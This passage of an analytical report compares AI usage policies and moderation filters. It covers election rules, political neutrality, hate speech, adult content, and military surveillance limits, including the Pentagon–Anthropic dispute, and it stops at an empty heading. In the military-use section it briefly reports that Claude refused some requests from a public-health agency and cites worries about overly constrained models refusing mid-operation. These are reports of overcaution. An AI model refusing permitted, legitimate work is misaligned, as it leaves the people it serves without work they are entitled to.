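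A ban on deception seems better justified than a full ban for messages like the council candidate's. The voter loses nothing by reading an accurate message from a named sender, and a candidate without staff gains a lot. OpenAI accepts part of this reasoning in the legislation it supports. Its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) supports a Senate bill that would prohibit knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI content about federal candidates but would not prohibit honest campaigning with AI.

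### The 2026 midterms

The US midterm elections of 3 November 2026 took place under a mixture of these rules. OpenAI kept its ban on generating campaign messages at scale and refused to run political adverts on its platform. When users asked for pictures of election interference, it produced cartoons so that nobody would mistake them for photographs of real events. Anthropic allowed campaign writing but still banned personalised targeting. Its new policy, which permits such targeting, took effect nine days after the vote, so the midterms provide no evidence of its effects.

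One advert from this election cycle shows how little any single company's policy can control. In October 2025 the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which works to elect Republican senators, released a fake video of Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, saying of the government shutdown, "Every day gets better for us." Schumer had said this to a reporter, but not on camera, and a small label disclosed that the video was AI-generated.

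OpenAI's rules would forbid making such an advert because it is campaign material. Anthropic's and Google's rules are less clear, since both companies treat disclosure as relevant and the label was easy to miss. A campaign can get around OpenAI's ban by choosing a company with looser rules or by downloading a model and running it privately.

Platforms can also limit how such adverts spread, whichever tool made them. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta outlines political ad restrictions* that Meta planned to limit campaign and candidate promotions in the week before the vote, as it had done in earlier elections. Such limits affect honest adverts as well as deceptive ones.

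Many voters also consulted chatbots directly. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), about 10% of US conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics on Election Day. More than 5% were about elections or voting, roughly ten times the share in the October sample. Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. For judicial races and ballot measures, they were much more likely to ask Claude to help them decide.

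Voters often know very little about those contests, so a slanted answer could influence them more than it would in a Senate race. A usage policy doesn't prevent this, because a voter who asks for advice hasn't broken any rule. Whether the answer is slanted depends on how the company trains its model.

### US demands for political neutrality

In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A company that breaks these terms can lose its contract and have to pay for taking its model out of service.

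The order applies only to what agencies buy, so it is far narrower than the Chinese measures, which cover any service offered to the public. A company can still sell a partisan chatbot to everyone else. But most developers don't want to train a separate model for the government, so the order may also influence what ordinary users get. The order's idea of neutrality is also contested, because it singles out "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as a destructive ideology, which is itself a political judgment.

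Some state officials have gone further. In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, demanded documents from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after complaining that chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He suggested that the answers might be deceptive business practices. Such a ranking is largely opinion, so treating it as consumer fraud would give officials a way to punish political views they dislike.

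Anthropic and OpenAI both test their models for political bias. Anthropic gives Claude prompts that express views from across the political spectrum and checks whether it engages with them equally well. A model that defends one position at length and gives the opposing one a single sentence scores poorly. Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%. OpenAI's Model Spec makes objectivity the default, but a user can still ask for a one-sided argument.

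Equal treatment is easier to measure than truth, and the two can conflict. If one party claims that an election was stolen and the evidence shows that it wasn't, a model that gives both positions the same depth and sympathy may mislead the user. The executive order requires truthfulness as well as neutrality, but it doesn't specify what a model should do when an accurate answer favours one side.

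## Hate, insults and adult sexual content

People disagree about whether hateful language, insults and erotica harm anyone or only offend. If such content only offends, Mill's harm principle gives no reason to ban it. Supporters of bans can answer that serious offence is reason enough, or that the content does a kind of harm that is easy to overlook.

### Offence and social standing

Joel Feinberg's *Offense to Others* (1985) defends the offence principle, which holds that preventing serious offence to other people can be a good reason for a criminal law, even when the conduct harms nobody. Feinberg weighed the offence against the value of the conduct. He gave more weight to offence that is intense and lasting, and less if people can easily avoid it or have agreed to risk it. Conduct has more value the more it matters to the person or to society, and spite reduces that value. He imagined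 a bus whose passengers do one disgusting thing after another in front of a commuter who can't get off without being late. The commuter would have little reason to complain if they did the same things in private.

A conversation with a chatbot is private, and an adult who asks for an erotic story has chosen to read it, so the offence principle gives almost no reason to refuse. It gives a much better reason to stop a chatbot from producing unrequested erotica, or to filter the comments under a news article.

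Mill's worry about bans based on disgust applies here too, since many people were once disgusted to see a mixed-race couple holding hands. Feinberg could reply that holding hands matters more to the couple than the disgust matters to onlookers, but that depends on how someone weighs the two.

Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, argues in *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012) that hate speech should be judged by its damage to people's dignity rather than by the offence it causes. By dignity he means social status as an equal, not a feeling. Members of a minority need to be able to go to work or take their children to school confident that others accept them as equals. Posters declaring them vermin weaken that confidence, even among people who are hard to offend. Mocking a religion, by contrast, may hurt believers deeply without damaging their dignity.

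Ronald Dworkin, another legal philosopher, objected that a state that silences racists weakens its right to enforce anti-discrimination laws against them, because they never had a fair chance to oppose those laws. This objection hardly applies to companies, which pass no laws, but they do face a more practical one. It is hard to show that hate speech damages people's standing beyond the harm done by the discrimination that usually accompanies it, and moderators who enforce vague rules may silence the minorities they mean to protect.

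Waldron is also mainly concerned with what people can see around them, and a hateful leaflet that stays in a chat window doesn't change anyone's surroundings. His argument gives AI companies a reason to refuse when the user plans to publish the leaflet, but they often can't tell whether the user does.

### Which groups the rules protect

Four of the main texts list the attributes they protect. All four include race, ethnicity, religion, gender or sex, sexual orientation, disability, and nationality or national origin.

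| Text | Seven common attributes | Caste | Other details |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, filter | Yes | No | List begins "such as" |
| OpenAI, filter | Yes | Yes | Hatred of other groups counts as harassment |
| Anthropic, policy | Yes | Yes | List begins "including" |
| Meta, community standards | Yes | Yes | Serious disease; age combined with another attribute; partial protection for migrants |
| Google, policy | No list | No | Bans "hatred or hate speech" |
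| OpenAI, policy | No list | No | Bans "hate-based violence" |
| SpaceXSI, policy | No list | No | No hate clause |

Caste is an inherited social rank, most familiar from South Asia. India punishes some caste insults under a 1989 law. US federal law doesn't name caste as a protected characteristic, and in 2023 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have added it to state law. Amazon's omission may follow American law. It may also make little difference, because the "such as" in the definition allows for groups it doesn't name. The filter's training examples determine whether it recognises an insult about caste.

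None of the lists includes political opinion as a protected characteristic. Meta's standard for posts, *Hateful Conduct*, protects refugees and other migrants only from the most severe attacks, which leaves more room for arguments about immigration.

### From criticism to violence

The texts also differ in how hostile language must be to be covered. Amazon's filter has the broadest wording, since it covers language that "criticizes" a person or group on the basis of an identity. That arguably includes a column saying that evangelical voters are wrong about abortion. Meta restricts only direct attacks on people, not on "concepts or institutions", which is close to the line Waldron draws.

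Amazon has a second filter that covers insults against anyone. Google's policy bans "the insulting of others". Taken literally, that covers a best man's request for rude jokes for a wedding speech, although Google may make an exception on artistic grounds. Anthropic forbids shaming, humiliating or bullying individuals, which a friendly joke doesn't do. OpenAI's policy lists harassment, intimidation and defamation, and SpaceXSI's lists defamation and stalking, so neither clearly covers a single rude remark.

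Suppose a user asks for a pamphlet arguing that people from a particular caste are unfit for public office. The pamphlet doesn't call for violence or name anyone. Anthropic's policy forbids it because it promotes discrimination based on caste. Google's probably forbids it too, as hate speech. OpenAI's policy doesn't clearly apply, unless the company treats the pamphlet as interfering with human rights. SpaceXSI's applies only if the pamphlet is illegal where the user is.

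OpenAI probably left out a ban on hateful content deliberately, since its 2023 policy had one. Its filter still has a hate category and would probably flag the pamphlet, so a developer can use the filter to block content that OpenAI's current policy doesn't clearly forbid.

### Meta's change of January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on hate for Facebook, Instagram and Threads. PinkNews' *Anti-trans posts can stay, Meta board rules* (2025) reports that users may now call people mentally ill or abnormal because of their gender or sexual orientation. Meta justified this by citing political and religious debate. It also dropped its ban on claiming that transgender or gay people don't exist. Holocaust denial and racist caricatures such as blackface remained banned, according to Ocean State Media's *Meta Rolls Back Hate Speech Rules as Zuckerberg Cites ‘Recent Elections’*.

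Meta also changed its stated reasons. Its earlier text said that hate speech "creates an environment of intimidation and exclusion" and may promote violence offline. Meta deleted this reason, which is very close to Waldron's argument. Its remaining reason is that people speak and connect more freely when they "don't feel attacked", which concerns users' feelings more than their standing in society.

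The Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, criticised the company for making the changes "hastily", according to Reuters' *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025). But it let two disputed videos about transgender people stay up because it found that they didn't break the new rules. Its advice to remove the word "transgenderism" from the policy wasn't binding, and The Advocate reported that Meta was slow to act on it.

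Members of the Oversight Board disagreed about harm when they ruled on two anti-immigrant posts that Meta had left up. The majority overturned Meta's decisions, reasoning that Meta may consider how hateful posts accumulate on its platforms. A minority would have removed the posts only if they incited likely and imminent violence or discrimination, a test that resembles American free speech law. Waldron would side with the majority, because hundreds of posters might change someone's standing even though one rarely does.

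In February 2026 the Oversight Board (2026) overturned Meta again, this time for leaving up two posts that used emojis to compare Black people to monkeys. The Board called for moderation that recognises coded language, so enforcement needed improving at least as much as the rules did.

The rules for Llama Guard, Meta's AI filter, differ from those for Meta's platforms. Llama Guard's hate category covers content that demeans people for their personal characteristics, which includes calling gay people mentally ill. A developer using the filter might therefore block a remark that Meta allows on Facebook.

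Meta is also stricter with advertisers than with other users. The advertising version of Meta's *Hateful Conduct* bans slurs in any context, even where an ordinary post may use them. Meta may do this to protect its advertising business. Feinberg's principle could also explain the difference, since people choose which accounts to follow but can't easily avoid adverts.

### The same sentences in different filters

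Several research teams have sent identical text to different companies' products to test how often the results differ, which comparing definitions doesn't show.

In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) tested seven systems on more than 1.3 million sentences generated from templates. The systems were moderation filters from OpenAI and the French company Mistral, four general models, and Perspective, an older toxicity filter from Google's sister company Jigsaw. The 958,500 hateful sentences combined "all" or "some" with one of 125 groups and a hostile phrase, often followed by a call to exclude or hurt the group. Each group appeared with the same phrases, so differences in scores came from the group's name and the system.

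The average score for the hateful sentences, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's filter. The standard deviation across the seven systems was above 0.2 for 98 of the 125 groups. For sentences about "woke people", Mistral's filter averaged 0.943 and OpenAI's 0.417. The systems agreed much more about sentences containing the most severe slurs.

Some of this disagreement follows from the definitions. OpenAI's definition of hate covers religion but not political outlook, and its filter's average score was 0.814 for Christians, nearly twice its score for woke people. Mistral's filter scored the two groups almost the same. Fasching and Lelkes also found that OpenAI's filter flags text from a score of about 0.40, while Mistral's does so only above 0.629. If both filters gave a text 0.5, only OpenAI's would flag it, so the gaps in scores are an imperfect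 measure of disagreement about what to block.

The systems also differed in how hateful they rated positive sentences containing a slur, such as one calling the targeted group great people. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored such sentences between 0.855 and 0.998 when the slur was anti-Black, while OpenAI's filter scored them between 0.018 and 0.142. Mistral's filter scored praise for members of the Ku Klux Klan above 0.99, apparently because of the group's name, while OpenAI's scored it 0.03. Neither approach is obviously right, because praise for the Klan contains no hostile words but most Black readers would have good reason to find it threatening.

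Template sentences are less varied than real ones, and the general models received no definition of hate. The experiment therefore shows what each system labels as hate by default better than it shows how accurate the system would be on a real website.

For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent about five million queries to five commercial services in 2024, using collections of text that people had already labelled. The results below are for 50,000 comments from one collection, half of them toxic.

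| Service | Harmless comments flagged | Toxic comments missed |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% |

Perspective and Google's service come from the same corporate group but err in opposite directions, so a difference in corporate values is a poor explanation for the gap. The thresholds probably matter more, and Hartmann and colleagues found signs that poorly chosen thresholds caused some of the errors.

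The services did worse on hate that avoids slurs and open hostility. In a collection of such sentences, many of them written by a model, Perspective missed 75.4% of the toxic ones. Google's service relied heavily on the names of groups. Given 200 toxic and 200 harmless sentences about Jewish people, it flagged 385, including at least 185 of the harmless ones. The test used Amazon Comprehend rather than the Bedrock filter, and Microsoft has since replaced the service tested, so these error rates don't describe either company's current filter.

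Newer filters have similar trouble with reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use for themselves with affection or pride. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) compared the verdicts of eight newer systems and Perspective with labels that members of the targeted communities gave to 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more than chance would produce. The systems' scores across all the posts ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. For the anti-Black slur, every system scored below zero except Llama 3, which reached 0.04.

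The comparison is somewhat unfair to the filters, because the people labelling the posts were told to assume that the author belonged to the group, while a filter usually has no information about the author. Better instructions helped only a little. When Chance and Chang added a sentence to the policy of Google's ShieldGemma filter saying that reclaimed language was allowed, the filter's scores fell for both reclaimed and hateful posts. As a result, it wrongly flagged fewer posts but was no better at telling the two apart.

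Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge, an academic filter, on 308,308 sentences from the web. Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.604, but the kappa for Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard was only 0.301. The filters covered every kind of harm, so these figures include disagreements about more than hate.

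All three filters flagged sentences that mentioned transgender people more often than sentences that mentioned cisgender people. Qwen3Guard flagged 68.3% of the transgender sentences and 43.6% of the cisgender ones, while Llama Guard flagged 38.1% and 21.5%. These rates are far higher than they would be for ordinary web pages because at least one older filter had already flagged every sentence tested. A list of banned sexual words also flagged the transgender sentences more often, which suggests that some of the gap comes from sexual vocabulary rather than the mention of identity. Two students who reviewed 500 sentences would have kept 91.3% of those the newer filters flagged. This isn't a general error rate, because the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed.

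Rewriting a filter's definitions may not change its behaviour much. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) gave the rules of the social network Bluesky to Llama Guard, a filter, and Llama 4, a general model from the same company. Llama Guard often let through insults and nudity that the rules explicitly covered and that Llama 4 flagged.

### Rules on adult sexual content

| Text | Sexual content involving adults | Fiction or art |
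|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, policy | Bans depictions of sex acts, fetish content and "erotic chats" | No exception in the clause |
| Google, policy | Bans explicit content, such as pornography | Possible exception for artistic reasons |
| OpenAI, policy | Bans sexual violence and non-consensual intimate content | No general ban to need an exception |
| SpaceXSI, policy | Bans sexualised or pornographic images of real people | Fictional adults not mentioned |
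| AWS, filter | Covers sexual interest, activity or arousal, even if indirect | Developer sets the strength |

Anthropic's ban is the strictest of the four. It also covers depicting incest. The heading limits the ban to explicit content, but someone reading the incest rule literally might apply it to a retelling of *Oedipus Rex*. Anthropic separately forbids facilitating prostitution, which it lists under illegal activity even though prostitution is legal in Germany and parts of Nevada.

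Google's policy restricts sexual content based on its purpose, and gives "sexual gratification" as an example of what it bans. This resembles American obscenity law, which protects sexual works that have serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. SpaceXSI's limits instead depend on who is shown. Apart from its ban on illegal content, its policy does not prohibit explicit stories about fictional adults.

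OpenAI's written policy is about as permissive, but ChatGPT is stricter. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) promised freedom to create "without arbitrary restrictions". The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, wrote that this version of OpenAI's rules for its models allows erotica in appropriate contexts and wholly prohibits only sexual content involving minors. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an "adult mode" that would let verified adults ask for erotica.

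OpenAI delayed the feature twice. A spokesperson said the company still believed in "treating adults like adults" but had more urgent work, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again*. In March 2026 OpenAI shelved the plan indefinitely after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). In September the feature had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

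### An explicit scene in a novel

Suppose a novelist asks for an explicit scene between two consenting, fictional adults, and the scene matters to the plot.

| Policy or filter | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, policy | Forbidden | Depicts a sex act |
| Google, policy | Uncertain | Depends on the artistic exception |
| OpenAI, policy | Not forbidden | Adults, consensual |
| SpaceXSI, policy | Not forbidden, if legal | No real person or child |
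| AWS, filter | Covered | Describes sexual activity |
| Meta, filter | Covered | Contains erotica |

The offence principle gives companies no reason to refuse, because the novelist asked for the scene and readers can put the book down. Waldron's argument gives them little reason either. The legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon has made a similar claim about standing, that pornography subordinates women, but it applies far better to scenes that present degradation as exciting than to the novelist's scene.

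Small changes to the request would change the results. If the novelist based a character on a former partner whom readers could recognise, the scene might break SpaceXSI's rules on real people's likenesses. If the scene depicted a rape, OpenAI's ban on using its services for "sexual violence" might apply, though the phrase could mean committing violence rather than writing about it.

Whether the novelist can keep a sexual scene also depends on the software. A publisher that builds an editing tool with Claude on Bedrock can turn off Amazon's filter for sexual content, but Anthropic's ban still applies. The publisher could keep the scene by using a different model on Bedrock.

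### Convictions, customers and age checks

Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) gives two reasons for OpenAI's retreat from adult mode. Investors were alarmed by the sexualised images that Grok had produced, and OpenAI's system for predicting users' ages was wrong more than 10% of the time. Disapproval of erotica had little to do with the retreat, since the company defended the principle of adult mode even while delaying it.

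An adult whom the age-checking system mistakes for a teenager only loses access to erotica until they prove their age, but if the system mistook 10% of a million teenagers for adults, it would offer erotica to 100,000 minors. Teenagers who are identified correctly also need a safe version of the product. Dupré (2026) reports in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* that Common Sense Media found OpenAI's promised protections for teenagers weren't working properly. OpenAI's caution therefore partly reflects a concern for children that nearly everyone shares, rather than a distinctive view about sex.

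Anthropic's reasons are harder to identify because its policy doesn't give any. Many of its customers are businesses that wouldn't want erotica in a tool for their staff, but that explains only a strict default, not why the ban also covers publishers. Anthropic could let them switch explicit writing on, much as Amazon lets developers adjust its filter. Concern for its reputation, the cost of policing exceptions or moral disapproval could each explain why it doesn't.

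Companies can also have commercial reasons for permissive rules. TechSpot describes Grok as famous for its "Spicy mode", so explicit content helps distinguish Grok from ChatGPT. But SpaceXSI's limits are also consistent with the view that sexual content is acceptable unless it exploits a real person or a child.

The differences over hate are better evidence of different values. Anthropic names eight protected attributes, while SpaceXSI has no hate clause. Age checks have little to do with these differences, and all four companies have a commercial reason to prohibit hate, since they sell to businesses, most of which would presumably rather avoid racist output. Anthropic seems to give more weight to dignity and SpaceXSI to free speech, although SpaceXSI may also be relying on the law to deal with the worst cases.

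## Surveillance, policing and military use

Governments may lawfully do things that would be crimes for anyone else, such as tapping phones, detaining suspects and killing enemy soldiers. A ban on illegal activity therefore limits a government much less than it limits an ordinary user, so AI companies have to decide whether to add limits of their own.

### What the policies forbid

| Policy | Tracking people | Police and court decisions | Weapons and force | Exceptions |
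|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Bans tracking without consent, including facial recognition and predictive policing | Bans making or suggesting them | Bans developing or operating weapons, including targeting | Contracts with certain government customers |
| OpenAI | Bans mass domestic surveillance | Bans them without human judgement | Bans weapons development, but separate principles allow some targeting | Approval for national security and law enforcement |
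| Google | Bans tracking without consent | Bans harmful automated decisions without human supervision | Not named | Public benefit that outweighs the harm |
| SpaceXSI | Bans stalking and espionage | Bans high-stakes automated decisions | Bans biological, chemical and mass-destruction weapons | None stated for governments |

Anthropic's public rules are the strictest of the four companies'. Its users may not ask Claude to suggest whether to arrest someone, while the other three companies object only if no human really makes the decision. Anthropic also bans any law enforcement application that "violates or impairs the liberty" of a person. A literal reading would rule out most police work, since every arrest impairs someone's liberty, but the policy does let police and courts use Claude for legal research. Other clauses resemble the European Union's AI Act in forbidding users to infer people's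 emotions or sort them by race or religion from biometric data. Google and SpaceXSI have no equivalent of Anthropic's ban on finding content for a government to censor.

Suppose a detective with a warrant asks a model to map a suspect's movements from phone records. Anthropic's policy forbids this, because the suspect hasn't consented and the clause has no exception for warrants. Google's policy seems to forbid it too, unless the company decides the public would benefit enough. SpaceXSI's apparently allows it, since a lawful search is neither stalking nor espionage in the usual sense. OpenAI's would probably allow it if the company has approved the police force as a customer.

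OpenAI keeps most of its rules on state power in a separate document, *OpenAI Principles for National Security Partnerships*. The current usage policy incorporates these existing principles and their approval requirements, according to OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026). The principles rule out mass domestic surveillance, which includes "unauthorized or unconstrained" monitoring of people within a government's jurisdiction. Monitoring foreigners abroad certainly falls outside that description, and a programme that a legislature had authorised and a court supervised might too, however many people it monitored.

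The principles require "appropriate human judgment" in the use of force, but not a human decision about every action. A commander could decide what kind of target a weapon may attack, where and for how long, and the weapon could then choose individual targets. OpenAI compares its future decisions about particular customers to case law. It promises to share these precedents within the company but does not commit to publishing them.

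### Exceptions for governments

Anthropic's policy doesn't name the government customers that may get different terms, or list what they may do. One set of terms is known in some detail because of a lawsuit. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms for the US Department of Defense in January 2026 allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. They kept only some of the public policy's prohibitions, including those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

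The military's use of Claude differed greatly from what Anthropic's public policy suggested. The policy now in force bans "battlefield management" and targeting software, and the 2025 version also prohibited weapons development. Judging by the companies' public policies, Claude should have been the least useful to the military. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) cites reports that US forces used Claude in the operation that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. It also quotes Anthropic's statement that Claude was reportedly the Pentagon's most widely used frontier model.

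A public ban with private exceptions mainly shows what a company forbids the general public to do. Anthropic may object to a stalker who tracks people without their consent but not to an intelligence agency that does the same abroad. OpenAI's and Google's exceptions also make it hard to tell what they object to. OpenAI's November update preserves "any express permissions" in existing agreements, and Google decides for itself when the public benefit is large enough to justify an exception.

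Private limits may also be hard to enforce. Anthropic couldn't see how the department used Claude and had no technical way to stop a forbidden use, so both limits depended on the department keeping its word.

### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, now SpaceXSI. That autumn, according to the district court, the department told Anthropic to remove all usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract allow "any lawful use".

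Anthropic had different reasons for limiting surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. He said current models weren't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, but accepted that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". Better models could remove his objection to the weapons but would make his objection to surveillance more pressing.

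On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree and threatened to designate it a supply chain risk if it didn't. That label is for suppliers whose products might let an adversary sabotage or spy on military systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private companies' production, to obtain Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential. Amodei refused on 26 February, saying that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.

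The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving some up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to the military. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The following morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

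The department denied wanting either use that Anthropic prohibited. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes its spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying that the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and didn't want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". The dispute was therefore at least as much about who could set the limits as about the uses.

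### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Department of War on 27 February, the day of Trump's order. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes three "red lines" that rule out using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons and for high-stakes automated decisions. Two of these closely resemble the limits over which Anthropic had lost its contracts.

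The contract is less strict than that summary. It permits "all lawful purposes" and bars the AI from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". But the department's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't require a human to control each engagement. According to the Congressional Research Service, a commander can satisfy it by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself. OpenAI's clause might allow its models to be used in such a weapon, which Anthropic's limit would have forbidden for Claude.

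OpenAI relies more on technical barriers. The department can reach its models only through the cloud, OpenAI runs its own safety software, and OpenAI staff with security clearances help oversee the work. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would have to run the model on the device, which the agreement doesn't allow. The cloud-only restriction would prevent some uses that a promise alone wouldn't. But a cloud model could still help select targets before a weapon is launched. In *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, an OpenAI employee also doubts that running a killer drone from the cloud was ever realistic.

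The surveillance terms became stricter after the first announcement. On 2 March OpenAI published an amendment that prohibits intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sources. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), wouldn't use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. The *Windows on Theory* post welcomes these terms but notes that they don't rule out mass surveillance of foreigners and don't apply to domestic agencies such as the FBI. Digital Today reports that Mike Masnick of the blog Techdirt argued the contract could still allow domestic surveillance because it relies on Executive Order 12333, under which, he said, the NSA collects Americans' data overseas.

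Google's and SpaceXSI's terms are less clear. Both companies presumably accepted "any lawful use", since Hegseth's January order applied to every AI contract and he told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns.

### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had designated it under two laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the district court in San Francisco ruled mostly for Anthropic, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for criticising official policy. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect, and relied instead on a loss of trust. Lin struck down one of the two designations, along with Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but said the department was free to choose its own suppliers.

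A month later the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought the department had acted reasonably and rejected the claim of retaliation. The rulings concern different statutes, so both can stand, but the judges disagreed about the government's motives.

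On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would agree, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Civil liberty and the limits of the law

The best argument for Anthropic's surveillance limit is that privacy has depended on a shortage of staff as well as on law. CEPA's *The Battle Over AI Warfare and Surveillance* imagines an NSA linguist who understands all 22 Arabic dialects. The agency would have to save someone so rare for its most important targets, whereas a model can read everyone's messages. Agencies can also buy location records from data brokers. A few analysts can study only a few people's movements, but a model could search millions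 of records for everyone who attended a protest. An "all lawful uses" standard offers little protection if lawmakers never expected such searches to be possible.

A former Pentagon official took the opposite view in Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026), saying that the department already had enough policy on AI and autonomous weapons. If mass surveillance is already illegal, as Parnell claims, Anthropic's ban may have been unnecessary. But repeating the law's prohibition in the department's contract should then barely restrict it further, and OpenAI obtained such a clause within days. The department might reply that "mass surveillance" is vague and that it didn't want a supplier to interpret the term. That is a reason to define the term, as the amendment to OpenAI's contract partly does.

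OpenAI's public position leaves the same gap. In a reply to Amnesty International, OpenAI (2026) listed mass domestic surveillance among the illegal activities its policies prohibit. That ban clearly covers surveillance that breaks the law, but Amodei was concerned about surveillance that might be legal.

### National defence and unreliable tools

Military commanders need tools that work when people's lives depend on them. In the appeals court's majority opinion, Judge Gregory Katsas warned that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail. Michael also testified that Anthropic had suggested the department call it in real time to request an exception to one of its limits, but there is no time for such a call when a missile is approaching. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) argues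 in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier on which missions depend shouldn't keep control over lawful military uses.

Anthropic had much less control than this argument implies. It couldn't change or switch off a model that the department had already deployed, and the two disputed limits were only written terms. A better objection is that the model might refuse requests unexpectedly. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial version. But any company's model might refuse, and OpenAI kept more technical control than Anthropic had, since it runs and updates the safety software itself. If the main danger was that a supplier could interrupt an operation, replacing Anthropic with OpenAI increased that danger.

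The defence argument is a good reason for the department to buy from another supplier, but a much weaker reason to stop an aircraft manufacturer from using Claude for its accounting, as Hegseth's order to contractors would have done.

### An elected government or a private supplier

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and said that "unelected tech executives" shouldn't determine the fate of the armed forces. Voters can't remove Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, as they can a president. A company with different values might refuse to help defend an ally that most voters want to protect, and if only two or three companies made the best models, its refusal could override a democratic decision. OpenAI partly agrees, stating in its principles that "a small group of private actors" shouldn't decide how governments use AI.

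The reply is that declining to sell something is different from governing. Anthropic never claimed a right to stop the department from buying another model, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. A weapons manufacturer can also refuse a contract without setting foreign policy. This reply is weaker when a supplier is harder to replace, but Hegseth himself said he had many other suppliers to choose from.

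Appealing to democracy also doesn't settle how much power the executive should have. The directive on autonomous weapons is the department's own policy, and Hegseth could change it, although he would have to notify Congress within 30 days. The Congressional Research Service found that, as of April 2026, Congress hadn't legislated on the department's use of AI models or on their reliability. A company that agreed to "all lawful uses" was therefore accepting rules on autonomous weapons that the department had largely written for itself.

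OpenAI tried to avoid this problem by tying its contract to the laws and policies in force when it signed. But a company may not be able to hold the military to an old policy after the department has replaced it. Advocacy groups had a better answer in a letter quoted in Axios' *Congress urged to probe Pentagon-Anthropic clash* (2026). They wrote that protecting constitutional rights is "Congress's job" and that Americans shouldn't have to rely on a private company. Until Congress acts, a supplier's refusal gives lawmakers time to consider the question and leaves the decision to them.

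### Whether the ban prevented anything

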